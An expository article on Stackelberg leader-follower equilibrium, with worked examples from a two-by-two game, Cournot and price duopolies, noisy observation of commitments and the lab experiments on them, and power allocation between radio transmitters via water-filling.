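# Stackelberg equilibrium in resource-allocation games: a foresighted player against rivals who best-respond myopically

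## Nash play and anticipating the response

A Stackelberg equilibrium is a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. One player, the leader, anticipates how the others, the followers, will respond and chooses accordingly. The followers then respond as well as they can to that choice. Economists devised the idea for markets with only a few sellers, and engineers later applied it to problems such as dividing radio spectrum among transmitters. These settings all involve a limited resource. What one player takes changes what the others can get from it, so they adjust, and a player who foresees the adjustment may do better than one who doesn't.

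A game consists of players, numbered 1 to $K$, a set of available actions $A_k$ for each player $k$, and a payoff $U_k$ for each player, a number that depends on everyone's actions and that the player wants to be as high as possible. For a firm the action might be how much to produce and the payoff its profit. Write $a_k$ for player $k$'s action and $a_{-k}$ for the actions of everybody else. An action $a_k^*$ is a best response to $a_{-k}$ if

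$$U_k(a_k^*, a_{-k}) \ge U_k(a_k, a_{-k}) \quad \text{for every } a_k \in A_k.$$

If player $k$ has exactly one best response to each combination of the other players' actions, the player's response function, $BR_k$, gives that response. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each player, in which each action is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing their action alone.

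Players can reach a Nash equilibrium without calculating one. Suppose each player repeatedly observes what the others are doing and switches to a best response. This process may cycle, but if it settles, it does so at a Nash equilibrium, since otherwise some player would still want to switch. Su and van der Schaar (2009), in *A New Perspective on Multi-user Power Control Games in Interference Channels*, call a player who behaves this way myopic, meaning that it treats the others' actions as fixed and maximizes its immediate payoff. A foresighted player works out how the others will react and chooses the action that gives it the highest payoff after they have reacted. To do this, it needs information that a myopic player doesn't, above all the others' response functions.

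With player 1 as leader and player 2 as the only follower, $a_1^*$ is a Stackelberg choice for the leader if

$$U_1(a_1^*, BR_2(a_1^*)) \ge U_1(a_1, BR_2(a_1)) \quad \text{for every } a_1 \in A_1,$$

and the pair $(a_1^*, BR_2(a_1^*))$ is the Stackelberg equilibrium. The Nash test asks whether player 1 could gain by changing its action while player 2 stays put. Here player 2 moves too, along its response function, each time player 1 considers an alternative.

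With several followers there is a complication, because each follower's best response depends on the other followers as well as on the leader. Once the leader has fixed $a_1$, the followers are left with a smaller game among themselves. A Nash equilibrium of that smaller game is a follower equilibrium, written $NE(a_1)$, and the leader's test becomes

$$U_1(a_1^*, NE(a_1^*)) \ge U_1(a_1, NE(a_1)) \quad \text{for every } a_1 \in A_1.$$

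This makes sense as written only if each $a_1$ leads to a single follower equilibrium. Su and van der Schaar consider only radio channels where this holds.

Stackelberg equilibrium is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, whose 1934 book on markets with few participants appeared in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011). Eric Maskin, commenting on the book, credits its model with anticipating the much later concept of subgame perfect equilibrium. That concept requires players' plans to be best responses from every point in the game onward, which rules out empty threats. Von Stackelberg did not expect leadership to last. Wako and Ohta, in *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations*, quote the passage in which the firm that first gave in eventually makes "a new attempt to regain market dominance".

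### A two-by-two game

Su and van der Schaar illustrate foresight with a game small enough to solve by inspection, taken from Shoham, Powers and Grenager's *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (2006). One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

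The row player gets more from Down than from Up whichever column the other player chooses (2 rather than 1, or 4 rather than 3). A myopic row player therefore plays Down, and the column player's best response is Left. The resulting outcome, (Down, Left), gives the row player 2 and the column player 1, and is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

Suppose the row player anticipates the column player's response. The column player answers Down with Left, which gives the row player 2, and Up with Right, which gives the row player 3. Up is therefore the Stackelberg choice, and it also raises the column player's payoff from 1 to 2. (Up, Right) is not a Nash equilibrium, because with the column player on Right, the row player could switch to Down and collect 4. The row player has to forgo that 4 to sustain the outcome.

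The row player can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy, that is, to playing Up with some probability $p$ and Down otherwise. The column player then expects $1-p$ from Left and $2p$ from Right, and Right is at least as good once $p \ge 1/3$. As long as the answer is Right, the row player expects

$$3p + 4(1-p) = 4 - p,$$

which is highest when $p$ is as small as possible. At $p = 1/3$ it comes to $11/3$, about 3.67, provided the column player, who is now indifferent, breaks the tie by playing Right. If the tie went the other way the row player would get only $5/3$, but it can guard against this by playing Up very slightly more than a third of the time, at almost no cost.

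The mixture gives the column player an expected payoff of $2/3$, less than the 1 it had at the Nash equilibrium. Any other value of $p$ would give it more. So the follower can gain or lose when the leader gains, and in this game that depends on which commitments the leader can make.

Mixing also requires a follower who responds to the probability and can't see the move actually drawn. If the column player saw each move first, it would answer Up with Right and Down with Left. The row player would then expect $3p + 2(1-p)$, which is highest when it always plays Up, for a payoff of 3.

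### Why the leader does at least as well as at Nash

The improvement from 2 to 3 is no accident of these numbers. Take any game with one leader and one follower whose best response is always unique, and let $(a_1^N, a_2^N)$ be a Nash equilibrium. By definition $a_2^N$ is a best response to $a_1^N$. Since there is only one, $a_2^N = BR_2(a_1^N)$. The leader is free to choose $a_1^N$, so its Stackelberg payoff satisfies

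$$U_1(a_1^*, BR_2(a_1^*)) \ge U_1(a_1^N, BR_2(a_1^N)) = U_1(a_1^N, a_2^N).$$

The same argument works for several followers, with $NE$ in place of $BR_2$. Because it holds for any Nash equilibrium, a leader in a game with many equilibria does at least as well as in the one that gives it the highest payoff. The argument guarantees nothing for the followers, as the mixture above shows, and the leader's gain may be zero.

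The result assumes, among other things, that the leader knows the response function. If the row player has the column player's payoffs after Up the wrong way round, and the column player in fact gets 2 from Left and 0 from Right, then the column player answers Up with Left, and the row player gets 1 instead of a safe 2. Smaller mistakes can also hurt if the leader's strategy leaves little margin for error. If the column player gets 1.9 at (Up, Right) where the row player believes it gets 2, then at $p = 1/3$ the column player strictly prefers Left, and the row player's expected payoff drops from $11/3$ to $5/3$, below Nash. At $p = 0.4$, the row player would have expected 3.6, about 0.07 less than at $p = 1/3$, but the column player would still have chosen Right for any payoff at (Up, Right) above 1.5. The leader needs much less knowledge to secure its Nash payoff than to improve on it. It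 only has to know its own Nash action and be right that the follower will respond to it.

The follower also has to react to what the leader actually does. If the column player never observes the row player's action and expects Down, it plays Left even when the row player chooses Up, and the row player then earns 1.

Uniqueness matters because a follower with several best responses to $a_1^N$ might choose one other than $a_2^N$, and the leader could do worse as a result. For mixed commitments in games with finitely many actions, von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, show that even when the follower has several best responses, the leader's equilibrium payoffs, compared as a set, are at least as high as its payoffs in Nash and correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and no player gains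 by ignoring the advice. In their earlier report, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), they show that the leader's payoffs form an interval, which is a single number except in specially constructed games. In the two-by-two game that number is $11/3$.

The assumption that the leader is free to choose $a_1^N$ can fail when the equilibrium requires randomizing. Rock-paper-scissors has a single Nash equilibrium, in which both players pick each throw with probability one third and break even on average. A leader who can commit to those probabilities also breaks even, but one who has to announce a definite throw loses every time. Commitment can be limited in other ways, such as when a firm can commit only to a range of outputs. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* studies a leader who commits to one of a given collection of subsets of its actions. If the subsets divide the actions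 into intervals that don't overlap, the leader's payoff lies between its payoff in simultaneous play and its full Stackelberg payoff. With more general collections, it can fall below the lowest payoff the leader would get in simultaneous play.

### Leading without moving first

In textbook accounts, the leader usually moves first and the follower observes that move. In the resource games considered here, players typically share the resource for a long time and can change their actions as often as they like, so there may be no first move. Su and van der Schaar argue that the foresighted player doesn't need one. Whenever it changes its action, the myopic players keep readjusting for immediate improvement until they settle. If the foresighted player then keeps its action fixed, the outcome is the same as if it had moved first.

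In the two-by-two game, suppose play starts at the Nash equilibrium, with payoffs of 2 and 1, and the column player responds each round to the row player's previous move. When the row player switches to Up, the column player stays on Left for one round and the row player gets 1. The column player then moves to Right, and the row player gets 3 in every round for as long as it stays on Up. It has made up its loss by the end of the second round and is ahead from the third. If each round counts $\delta$ times as much to the row player as the one before, switching to Up and staying there gives it a higher total payoff than the Nash equilibrium when $1 + 3\delta/(1-\delta)$ exceeds $2/(1-\delta)$, that is, when $\delta > 1/2$.

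Switching from Up to Down would earn the row player 4 in the next round, but the column player would return to Left the round after. A row player who alternates between Up and Down to exploit this delay gets 4 and 1 by turns, an average of 2.5, which is less than staying on Up would earn. Shoham and colleagues conclude that among several adapting players "one cannot separate learning from teaching". By sticking to an action that looks inferior, the row player teaches the column player to respond in a way that benefits both.

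What the leader can teach depends on how the follower learns. Shoham and colleagues describe fictitious play, an old learning rule in which a player counts how often the opponent has used each action and best-responds to those frequencies. Against a column player who learns this way, the row player can play Up in slightly more than a third of the rounds and Down in the rest, and its average payoff approaches $11/3$. The row player doesn't have to announce its mixed commitment, but the column player must keep counting and never notice a pattern in the order of the moves.

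When there are several followers, each one's adjustment affects the others, and holding an action fixed doesn't help the leader if the followers never settle. In the radio channels that Su and van der Schaar consider, the followers treat the leader's signal as background noise, and their readjustments converge to a single equilibrium among the followers for any signal level the leader picks. Their argument concerns only the payoff after everyone has settled. A leader that cares a lot about the first few rounds, or whose rivals adjust slowly, may lose more during the wait than it gains afterward.

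The more serious doubt is whether the others will stay myopic. Heertje (1996), in *On Stackelberg's oligopoly theory*, concludes that the Nash outcome will emerge in a dynamic game between firms, and von Stackelberg's own remark about the firm that tries again for dominance points to the same weakness. This matters more in games where a follower earns less than it would as leader, because it then has a reason to stop following. The column player above has no such reason, since it gets 2 by following a row player who holds to Up. If it instead held to one column and let the row player respond, the row player would always choose Down and the column player would get at most 1.

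### When one player's choice limits another's

So far each player has had a fixed set of actions, and the leader could influence only which action a follower prefers. Often the leader can also influence which actions are available to the follower. For example, two flatmates might share a 100-litre hot-water tank, with one wanting 70 litres and the other 60. If the first uses 70, the second can use at most 30. This is a coupled constraint, meaning that the choices available to one player depend on what another has chosen. It is also a shared constraint, because the same condition limits both flatmates, namely that their total use cannot exceed 100 litres.

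The follower's best response is now the best of the choices the leader has left it. Changing the definition of Nash equilibrium in the same way gives a generalized Nash equilibrium. The proof that a leader does at least as well as at Nash still holds as long as the follower's best response remains unique and the leader can still choose its Nash action. In the tank example, the flatmate who leads takes its 70 litres, and the other's best response is to use the remaining 30. But if both try to use the amounts they wanted, they need 130 litres, and their payoffs don't determine which of them has to use less.

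## Two firms choosing how much to produce

Unlike the flatmates, who close off each other's options, two firms that sell the same product can each produce as much as they like. They affect each other only through the price, which falls as total output rises.

Let firm 1 produce $q_1$ and firm 2 produce $q_2$, both at zero cost, and let the price be $12 - Q$, where $Q = q_1 + q_2$. Firm 1's profit is then

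$$U_1 = q_1(12 - q_1 - q_2).$$

If firm 1 treats $q_2$ as fixed, its profit peaks where the derivative $12 - 2q_1 - q_2$ equals zero, which gives the response function $BR_1(q_2) = 6 - q_2/2$. Firm 2's response function has the same form, so each firm makes half a unit less for every extra unit its rival makes. Both firms are best-responding only when each makes 4 units. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16. Economists call this Nash equilibrium the Cournot equilibrium, after Augustin Cournot, the French mathematician who analysed such a market in 1838.

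If firm 1 leads, it puts firm 2's response into its own profit before choosing:

$$U_1(q_1, BR_2(q_1)) = q_1\left(6 - \tfrac{q_1}{2}\right) = 18 - \tfrac{1}{2}(q_1 - 6)^2.$$

This is highest at $q_1 = 6$, where firm 1 earns 18. Firm 2 responds with 3 and earns 9.

| | Outputs (firm 1, firm 2) | Price | Profits (firm 1, firm 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash (Cournot) | 4, 4 | 4 | 16, 16 |
| Firm 1 leads | 6, 3 | 3 | 18, 9 |
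| Both try to lead | 6, 6 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Firms collude | 3, 3 | 6 | 18, 18 |

Leading raises firm 1's profit by only 2 and lowers firm 2's by 7, while buyers benefit from the lower price. As in the two-by-two game, the leader has to resist a choice that pays more in the short run. While firm 2 produces 3, firm 1 could earn 20.25 by cutting its output to 4.5, but firm 2 would then expand again.

Firm 1 doesn't need to move first here either. If both firms start by producing 4 and firm 1 raises its output to 6, it earns 12 per period until firm 2 adjusts and 18 per period from then on. If firm 2 takes one period to adjust, the switch pays when $\delta > 2/3$, with $\delta$ defined as in the two-by-two game.

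Under the leader's profit formula, missing the best output by one unit lowers firm 1's profit by only half a unit, and every output strictly between 4 and 8 earns it more than the Nash profit of 16. Errors mattered more in the two-by-two game because the follower's response there jumped from one column to the other, whereas firm 2's output changes gradually. Firm 1's advantage still depends on firm 2 responding. Suppose firm 2 cuts its output by $s$ units for each unit that firm 1 adds beyond 4. At an output of 6, firm 1 earns $12 + 12s$, which exceeds the Nash profit only if $s$ is above $1/3$. The actual value is $1/2$, which leaves some margin, but if firm 2 doesn't react at all, firm 1 earns only 12.

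### Two would-be leaders

If both firms commit to producing 6, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. Either could then earn 9 per period by cutting its output to 3, but each would rather the other did. A firm that holds out for another period gives up that 9, but if its rival then cuts output, it earns 18 instead of 9 in every period that the rival keeps producing 3. Van Damme and Hurkens (2004), in *Endogenous price leadership*, call this kind of fight a Stackelberg war.

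Both firms could also stop trying to lead and go back to best-responding myopically. If they adjust at the same time, their outputs go from 6 each to 3, then 4.5, then 3.75, and so on toward 4, with the distance from 4 halving at each step. If one firm then made a new bid for dominance, as von Stackelberg described, the fight would start again.

### When the leader expands and when it holds back

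For a general game with one follower, where actions are numbers and the response function is smooth, the leader's first-order condition is

$$\frac{\partial U_1}{\partial a_1} + \frac{\partial U_1}{\partial a_2} \cdot BR_2'(a_1) = 0.$$

The first term is the direct effect of the leader's own action on its payoff, the only effect a myopic player considers. The second term multiplies the effect of the follower's action on the leader's payoff by the slope of the follower's response function. When firm 1 produces 6 units in the duopoly, the direct effect is $12 - 12 - 3 = -3$. One more unit from firm 2 would lower firm 1's profit by 6, and the slope is $-1/2$, so the second term is $+3$ and the two terms cancel.

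At a Nash equilibrium the direct effect is zero (unless the leader is at the edge of its range), so the sign of the second term determines which way the leader should move. In the duopoly this term is $(-4)(-1/2) = +2$, so the leader produces more. Each of the two factors can be positive or negative, which gives four combinations of signs.

| | Follower does less as the leader does more | Follower does more as the leader does more |
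|---|---|---|
| Follower's action hurts the leader | Leader expands: output of the same product | Leader holds back: advertising that provokes more advertising |
| Follower's action helps the leader | Leader holds back: contributions to a shared project | Leader expands: prices of competing products |

In general, the sign at the Nash equilibrium shows only in which direction a small move raises the leader's payoff. If the leader's payoff along the response function has a single peak, as it does in the output game, the sign also shows in which direction the leader's best choice lies.

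If the leader's payoff has a single peak, the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria coincide when the second term is zero at the Nash equilibrium. This happens when the follower's action doesn't affect the leader's payoff at the margin, or when the follower doesn't respond to the leader. For example, if firm 2 can produce at most 2 units, it produces 2 for any output of firm 1 up to 8, so its response function is flat over that range. Firm 1 then produces 5 and earns 25 whether it is myopic or foresighted. If it produced 6, expecting firm 2 to respond as it would without the limit, it would earn 24.

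### Why a price follower may earn more than the leader

Both firms would like to lead in the output game, but price competition between firms with similar but not identical products works differently. Van Damme and Hurkens use a model in which each firm's sales fall with its own price and rise with its rival's. In a version with round numbers and zero costs, firm $i$ sells $12 - p_i + 0.8p_j$ units, and its best response to the rival's price is $6 + 0.4p_j$. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm charges 10 and earns 100.

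The leader benefits when the follower charges more, and the follower raises its price when the leader does, so the leader raises its price to about 12.35. The follower raises its own only to 10.94. The leader earns 103.8 and the follower 119.7. Both gain, but the follower gains far more because it benefits from the leader's high price while charging less itself.

Van Damme and Hurkens briefly explain why this happens whenever the firms are identical. If both charged the leader's price, they would earn the same (117.7 in the example). The follower earns more by switching to its best response, a lower price, which takes customers from the leader. The leader still earns more than at the Nash equilibrium, since it could have chosen the Nash price.

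The follower earned less than its Nash profit in the output game and more than the leader in the price game. Von Stengel (2010) proves in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* that, under fairly broad conditions, one of these two outcomes must occur. The game must be symmetric and have a unique symmetric Nash equilibrium, and a best-responding player's payoff must move in only one direction as the other player's choice rises.

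The result follows if choices lie in an interval and best responses are unique and continuous. Let $f(x)$ be the payoff of a player who best-responds to $x$, and suppose first that $f$ is increasing, as it is with prices. Let the leader choose $x$, let the follower respond with $y$, and let $x^N$ be the Nash choice. If $x$ equals $x^N$, the outcome is the same as at Nash. If $x$ is below $x^N$, the follower gets less than at Nash, because $f(x) < f(x^N)$. If $x$ is above $x^N$, then $y$ is below $x$, because the best response to $x$ equals $x$ only when $x = x^N$ and is below $x$ for all higher $x$. The leader then gets at most $f(y)$, the highest payoff available against $y$, and $f(y) < f(x)$, so the leader gets less than the follower. When $f$ is decreasing, as it is with outputs, the same argument works with the directions reversed.

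This makes it hard to say who will lead. Von Stengel (2003) points out, in an earlier report also titled *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, that either both firms want to move first or both want to move second.

Van Damme and Hurkens try to settle the question for two firms with different costs. They use a timing game by Hamilton and Slutsky in which each firm can set its price early or wait, and a firm that waits sees any price its rival has set early. The game has three equilibria in which neither firm randomizes. In one, both firms set their Nash prices early, and in the other two, one firm leads while the other waits. To choose among them, van Damme and Hurkens apply risk dominance, a criterion developed by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. It starts with players who are unsure which of two equilibria the other will play, and traces how their expectations adjust until they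 agree on one.

The low-cost firm leads because the high-cost firm has more to gain from waiting. If the firms in the example above had unit costs of 2 and 1, the high-cost firm would gain 15.4 by following instead of leading, and the low-cost firm would gain 14.8. Van Damme and Hurkens reached the same conclusion for outputs in an earlier paper, so the low-cost firm gets the better role when firms choose quantities and the worse one when they choose prices. But if each firm can only wait or set its leader price, the same criterion no longer selects the low-cost firm as leader.

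### A follower who sees the leader's move imperfectly

All of this assumes that the follower knows what the leader has done. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that "even a slight amount of noise" in the follower's observation of the leader's choice eliminates the leader's advantage.

His example reduces the output duopoly to two choices per firm, S for the Stackelberg output and C for the Cournot output. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through it by computer, with these payoffs (the leader's first):

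| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader gets 1 more from C than from S whatever the follower does, and the follower does best by matching the leader. If they move at the same time, the only equilibrium is (C, C), and each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's move first, the leader plays S and the follower matches it, so the leader gets 5 and the follower gets 2.

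Now suppose the follower sees a signal, s or c, that correctly indicates the leader's choice 99% of the time. If the follower trusts it, the leader expects $0.99 \times 5 + 0.01 \times 3 = 4.98$ from S and only 4.02 from C, so it still prefers S. But a follower who is certain that the leader plays S will treat c as an error and still play S, its best response. If the follower plays S after either signal, the leader does better by switching to C, which gives it 6. The Stackelberg outcome is therefore not an equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning one in which nobody randomizes.

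The outcome (C, C) does survive. The follower expects C, treats any s as an error and plays C regardless, so the leader has no reason to try S. The same reasoning applies to other games in which the follower always has a single best response. Once the follower is sure of the leader's action, the signal adds no information, so the pure equilibria are exactly those of the simultaneous-move game, whether the signal is wrong once in a hundred times or once in a million.

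Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomize. Bagwell's game has one very close to the Stackelberg outcome. In it, the leader plays S with probability $x$, and the follower always plays S after signal s and plays S with probability $r$ after signal c.

After c, playing S gains the follower 1 if the leader really chose S and loses it 1 if the leader chose C. It is willing to randomize only if these are equally likely, so

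$$0.01x = 0.99(1-x), \quad\text{which gives } x = 0.99.$$

For the leader, C is worth 1 more than S for a given action of the follower, and having the follower play S is worth 2. The leader is therefore indifferent if choosing S makes the follower exactly one half more likely to play S:

$$(0.99 + 0.01r) - (0.01 + 0.99r) = 0.98(1-r) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad\text{which gives } r \approx 0.49.$$

In this equilibrium the leader plays S 99% of the time and gets 4.99, almost the full Stackelberg payoff. More generally, when the signal is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the leader plays S with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $r = (1-4\varepsilon)/(2-4\varepsilon)$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the outcome approaches the Stackelberg outcome. Turocy finds that the equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time, since $r$ falls to zero at $\varepsilon = 1/4$.

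In a third equilibrium, the leader plays S only 1% of the time and gets about 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens propose a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the equilibrium close to Stackelberg. Bagwell's game is not unusual in having such an equilibrium. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that, except in games whose payoffs coincide in special ways, a game with small noise always has an equilibrium outcome near at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise.

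The equilibrium close to Stackelberg requires rather strange behavior. The leader has to play C just often enough to keep the follower unsure what it played after a c signal, although it gains nothing from getting the proportion right. Ordinary mistakes could replace this deliberate mixing. If a leader who intends to play S slips and plays C more than 1% of the time, a c signal is more likely to reflect a slip than a misreading. The follower should then believe the signal, so the leader does best to intend S.

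A similar problem arises when the follower must pay a little to see the leader's move perfectly. A follower who can predict the leader's output won't pay, and a leader whose output isn't checked does better by producing its Nash output. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in standard models of output and price leadership, even a small cost of looking leads to the same equilibrium payoffs as if the follower couldn't see the leader's move. Commitment regains its value if players are boundedly rational, for instance if they choose better actions more often than worse ones but not every time.

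### What happened in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's claim with students at Humboldt University in Berlin. They used a game with the same structure, and paid the following amounts in German marks:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

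They divided 120 economics students equally among three versions, in which the signal was wrong 0%, 1% or 10% of the time. Each student kept the same role for five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. In the noisy versions, the leader wrote a choice on a sticker and stuck it inside an envelope. A draw from 100 numbered chips then determined whether the experimenters wrote the right or the wrong choice on the outside. The follower opened the envelope after deciding, so both players knew after each round what the other had really done. Another 22 students played ten rounds with 10% noise.

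| Session | Leaders choosing S, first round | Leaders choosing S, last round | Rounds ending in (S, S) | Rounds ending in (C, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 69% | 22% |
| 1% noise | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 74% | 13% |
| 10% noise, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 47% | 40% |
| 10% noise, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 61% | 24% |

Noise of 10% made leaders choose S less often at first, but they returned to it as they gained experience. With 1% noise, they ended up choosing S more often than leaders whose moves were fully visible. Huck and Müller suspect that the students in the version without noise got bored with a game they had understood by the second round and began to vary their choices. In the ten-round session, two leaders made all the C choices in the last three rounds. They said afterward that C seemed less risky because S could leave them with only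 1.60.

Bagwell's pure equilibrium requires followers to ignore the signal and play C. But Huck and Müller found that followers who saw s played C in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5%), compared with 10.4% when there was no noise and followers saw the leader's actual S. Followers mostly treated the signal as if it were the leader's move, and leaders learned that they could rely on this. With 10% noise and followers who always trust the signal, a leader expects 4.48 marks from S and 3.52 from C.

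The evidence for the mixed equilibrium is weaker than the evidence against the pure one. In the last rounds of the 1% and the ten-round sessions, the share of leaders playing S was statistically compatible with the predicted 99% and 90%. The follower's side is harder to test because c signals were scarce. Over all the noisy rounds, followers who saw c played S only about 14% of the time, while the equilibrium rate is 49% with 1% noise and 37.5% with 10%. Followers had good reason to believe the signal, since leaders in the 1% session played C in 17% of rounds, which made a c about 95% likely to be true. Bagwell's argument depends on the follower being almost certain of the leader's choice before seeing the signal, and these leaders weren't that predictable. The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four versions of the game and again finds no support for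 Bagwell among experienced players.

Leaders with only two outputs to choose from couldn't settle for a partial advantage, and their followers had few ways to resist. Huck, Müller and Normann (2001), in *Stackelberg beats Cournot*, compared markets in which two firms chose quantities one after the other with markets in which they chose at the same time. They ran each kind of market with randomly changing partners and with fixed pairs. With either matching, total output and efficiency (the total benefit to buyers and firms) were higher when one firm led. The theory likewise predicts that leadership in the duopoly with price $12 - Q$ raises output from 8 to 9 and total benefit from 64 to 67.5, out of a possible 72.

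Firms also competed less intensely when they kept the same partner, both in the simultaneous markets and in those with a leader. In the simultaneous markets, fixed pairs partly colluded, while firms with changing partners settled at the Cournot equilibrium. The ability to retaliate later may explain this. In the duopoly, if both firms make 3, the leader earns 18, the same as it does by leading, and the follower earns 18 instead of 9. The follower could earn 20.25 by making 4.5, which would reduce the leader's profit to 13.5, but in a lasting pair the leader could go back to 6 the next time.

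A follower that expects to face the same leader again can also put pressure on it by producing more than its best response. If the follower answers an output of 6 with 4 instead of 3, it gives up 1 unit of profit and costs the leader 6, which leaves the leader with 12, less than it would earn at Nash. A myopic follower would never do this, but a more foresighted one might accept the loss to get the leader to produce less.

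## Two transmitters sharing a radio band

A radio transmitter that can use several frequencies has to divide its power among them, whereas each firm in the duopoly chose a single number. By choosing how to divide its power, a foresighted transmitter can draw its rival toward some frequencies and away from others.

Su and van der Schaar consider a band divided into $F$ narrow frequency bins. Several transmitters use the band at the same time, each sending to its own receiver, and every receiver also picks up the other transmitters' signals. Take two transmitters, and let $P_1^f$ and $P_2^f$ be the power they put in bin $f$. Let $n_1^f$ be the noise at receiver 1 and $\alpha_2^f$ the strength with which transmitter 2's signal arrives there, both measured relative to how well transmitter 1's own signal gets through. If the receiver treats the unwanted signal as noise and doesn't try to decode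 and subtract it, transmitter 1 can send data at the rate

$$R_1 = \sum_{f=1}^{F} \log_2\left(1 + \frac{P_1^f}{J_f}\right), \qquad \text{with } J_f = n_1^f + \alpha_2^f P_2^f.$$

Here $J_f$ is the noise plus interference at receiver 1. Swapping the indices gives $R_2$. Each transmitter's payoff is its rate, and its total power cannot exceed its budget, $P_1^{\max}$ or $P_2^{\max}$.

### Water-filling as the myopic response

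Hold transmitter 1's powers fixed, and write $I_f = n_2^f + \alpha_1^f P_1^f$ for the noise plus interference at receiver 2. A little extra power in bin $f$ raises transmitter 2's rate in proportion to $1/(I_f + P_2^f)$. If $I_f + P_2^f$ is higher in one of the bins it uses than in another bin, transmitter 2 gains by moving power out of the first and into the other. At its best response, the sum therefore has the same value $w$ in every bin it uses, and bins with $I_f \ge w$ get no power:

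$$P_2^f = \max(0,\; w - I_f), \qquad \text{with } w \text{ such that } \sum_f P_2^f = P_2^{\max}.$$

Engineers call this water-filling. If the $I_f$ are the heights of an uneven floor and the power is water poured over it, the surface settles at $w$.

The value of $w$ can be calculated directly. If the bins are numbered from the lowest $I_f$ to the highest and transmitter 2 uses the $m$ quietest, then $w = (P_2^{\max} + I_1 + \dots + I_m)/m$. The correct $m$ is the largest one for which $I_m$ is below $w$. Altman, Avrachenkov and Garnaev (2007), in *Closed form solutions for symmetric water filling games*, derived a formula of this kind for a single transmitter, and Su and van der Schaar extended it to include a leader's interference.

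When every transmitter is myopic, each one water-fills against the others' latest powers. This changes the interference the others face, so they water-fill again. *Convergence of Iterative Water-Filling in Multi-User Non-Cooperative Power Control* (Wang, 2025) reviews conditions under which this process settles at a Nash equilibrium. Weak interference is sufficient, but strong interference can make the powers cycle or diverge. Altman and colleagues study a symmetric game in which each rival's signal arrives at $g$ times the strength of the wanted one. The game has one Nash equilibrium when $g$ is below 1 and infinitely many when $g$ equals 1, because users can then swap power between bins while all still best-responding. Interference in Su and van der Schaar's channels is weak enough to rule out these multiple equilibria.

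### The leader's problem

A foresighted transmitter 1 chooses its powers knowing that transmitter 2 will water-fill against them. Its problem is a bilevel program, an optimisation problem that has another player's optimisation problem among its constraints:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{P_1}\quad & R_1(P_1, P_2) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \textstyle\sum_f P_1^f \le P_1^{\max}, \quad P_1^f \ge 0, \\
& P_2 \text{ maximises } R_2(P_1, \cdot) \text{ within transmitter 2's budget.}
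\end{aligned}
$$

To solve it, the leader has to know the follower's noise and budget, how strongly its own signal reaches the follower's receiver, and that the follower water-fills.

Su and van der Schaar's first example has two bins, and each transmitter has 10 units of power. The leader's noise is 4 in bin 1 and 1 in bin 2, and the follower's is 1 in bin 1 and 4 in bin 2, so each transmitter's quiet bin is the other's noisy one. Each signal reaches the other receiver at half strength ($\alpha = 0.5$ throughout).

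If the leader puts $x$ units in bin 1 and $10 - x$ in bin 2, the follower faces noise plus interference of $1 + 0.5x$ in bin 1 and $9 - 0.5x$ in bin 2. These always add to 10, and the follower has 10 units of power, so the water level is $(10+10)/2 = 10$. The follower therefore puts $9 - 0.5x$ in bin 1 and $1 + 0.5x$ in bin 2.

The same calculation shows that a myopic leader puts $6 - 0.5y$ in bin 1 when the follower has $y$ there. Both transmitters are best-responding only at $x = 2$ and $y = 8$, which gives each a rate of $\log_2(10/8) + \log_2(10/2) \approx 2.644$ bits. Myopic transmitters approach this point quickly. If both start with an even split and take turns adjusting, the leader's power in bin 1 goes from 5 to 3.5, 2.375 and 2.09.

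A foresighted leader substitutes the follower's response into its own rate:

$$R_1(x) = \log_2\left(1 + \frac{x}{8.5 - 0.25x}\right) + \log_2\left(1 + \frac{10 - x}{1.5 + 0.25x}\right).$$

This falls all the way from $x = 0$ to $x = 10$, so the leader does best by leaving bin 1 empty.

| | Leader's power (bins 1, 2) | Follower's power (bins 1, 2) | Leader's rate | Follower's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
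| Nash | 2, 8 | 8, 2 | 2.644 | 2.644 |
| Stackelberg | 0, 10 | 9, 1 | 2.939 | 3.474 |
| Each keeps to its quiet bin | 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 3.459 | 3.459 |

In the last row, the follower's myopia still hurts the leader. The follower gains about 0.015 bits by putting its tenth unit of power in the leader's bin, while the leader loses 0.52 bits. The leader can't prevent this, since it has already moved all its power out of bin 1.

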